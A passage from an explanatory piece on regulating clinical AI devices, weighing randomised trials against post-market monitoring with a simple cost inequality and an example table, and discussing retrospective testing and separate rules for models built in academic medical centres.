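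Trials are also expensive, and a manufacturer may update its software before one ends, so the result can apply to a version no longer in use. Even a trial as large as MASAI tested only one product with one type of mammography machine. Data from ordinary use, by contrast, come from the deployment distribution itself, including its scanners, patients and unreadable photographs.

The choice depends largely on how quickly monitoring would expose a bad device. Let q be the chance that a new device works as claimed, B its yearly benefit if it does, and H its yearly harm if it doesn't. Let T be the length of a trial in years and M the time before monitoring exposes a failure. On average, waiting for a trial costs q · B · T in lost benefit, and approving the device at once costs (1 − q) · H · M in harm. The trial is the better choice if

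(1 − q) · H · M > q · B · T

For a two-year trial, this gives the following invented examples:

| Chance that the device works | Harm if it fails | A trial is better if monitoring takes longer than |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Equal to the benefit | 18 years |
| 90% | Five times the benefit | 3.6 years |
| 50% | Equal to the benefit | 2 years |
| 50% | Five times the benefit | 5 months |

The calculation favours trials because it assumes that their results hold wherever the device will be used. It also assumes that someone is monitoring the device. M can be a few days for a jump in the recall rate, but it is years for cancers that a screening system misses. It was about three years for the first Epic model, and university researchers discovered that failure because they went looking for it. Independent American hospitals monitor their models less than hospitals in health systems do, and they are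 also the least able to protect themselves, so the argument for relying on monitoring is weakest for them.

A requirement between these two positions would cost much less than a trial. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Abulibdeh, Lunde and colleagues propose three stages of evidence, the first of which is a retrospective test on diverse and representative data before clearance. The Grampian study, which used stored mammograms, shows how much such a test can reveal without putting any patient at risk. A regulator could reasonably require one for almost every diagnostic device. It could reserve randomised trials for devices that change who gets examined or treated, because stored images can't show how doctors and patients will react to the output.

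Models that hospitals build for their own use fit neither position well, since each may serve a single site and change often. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create separate rules for models developed and used in academic medical centres. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he wants these models neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. An academic medical centre can test a model on data from the patients it will serve, which a national manufacturer cannot do for every customer. But the centre would also be checking its own work, so the rules would need to make it publish the results or let outsiders repeat the test.
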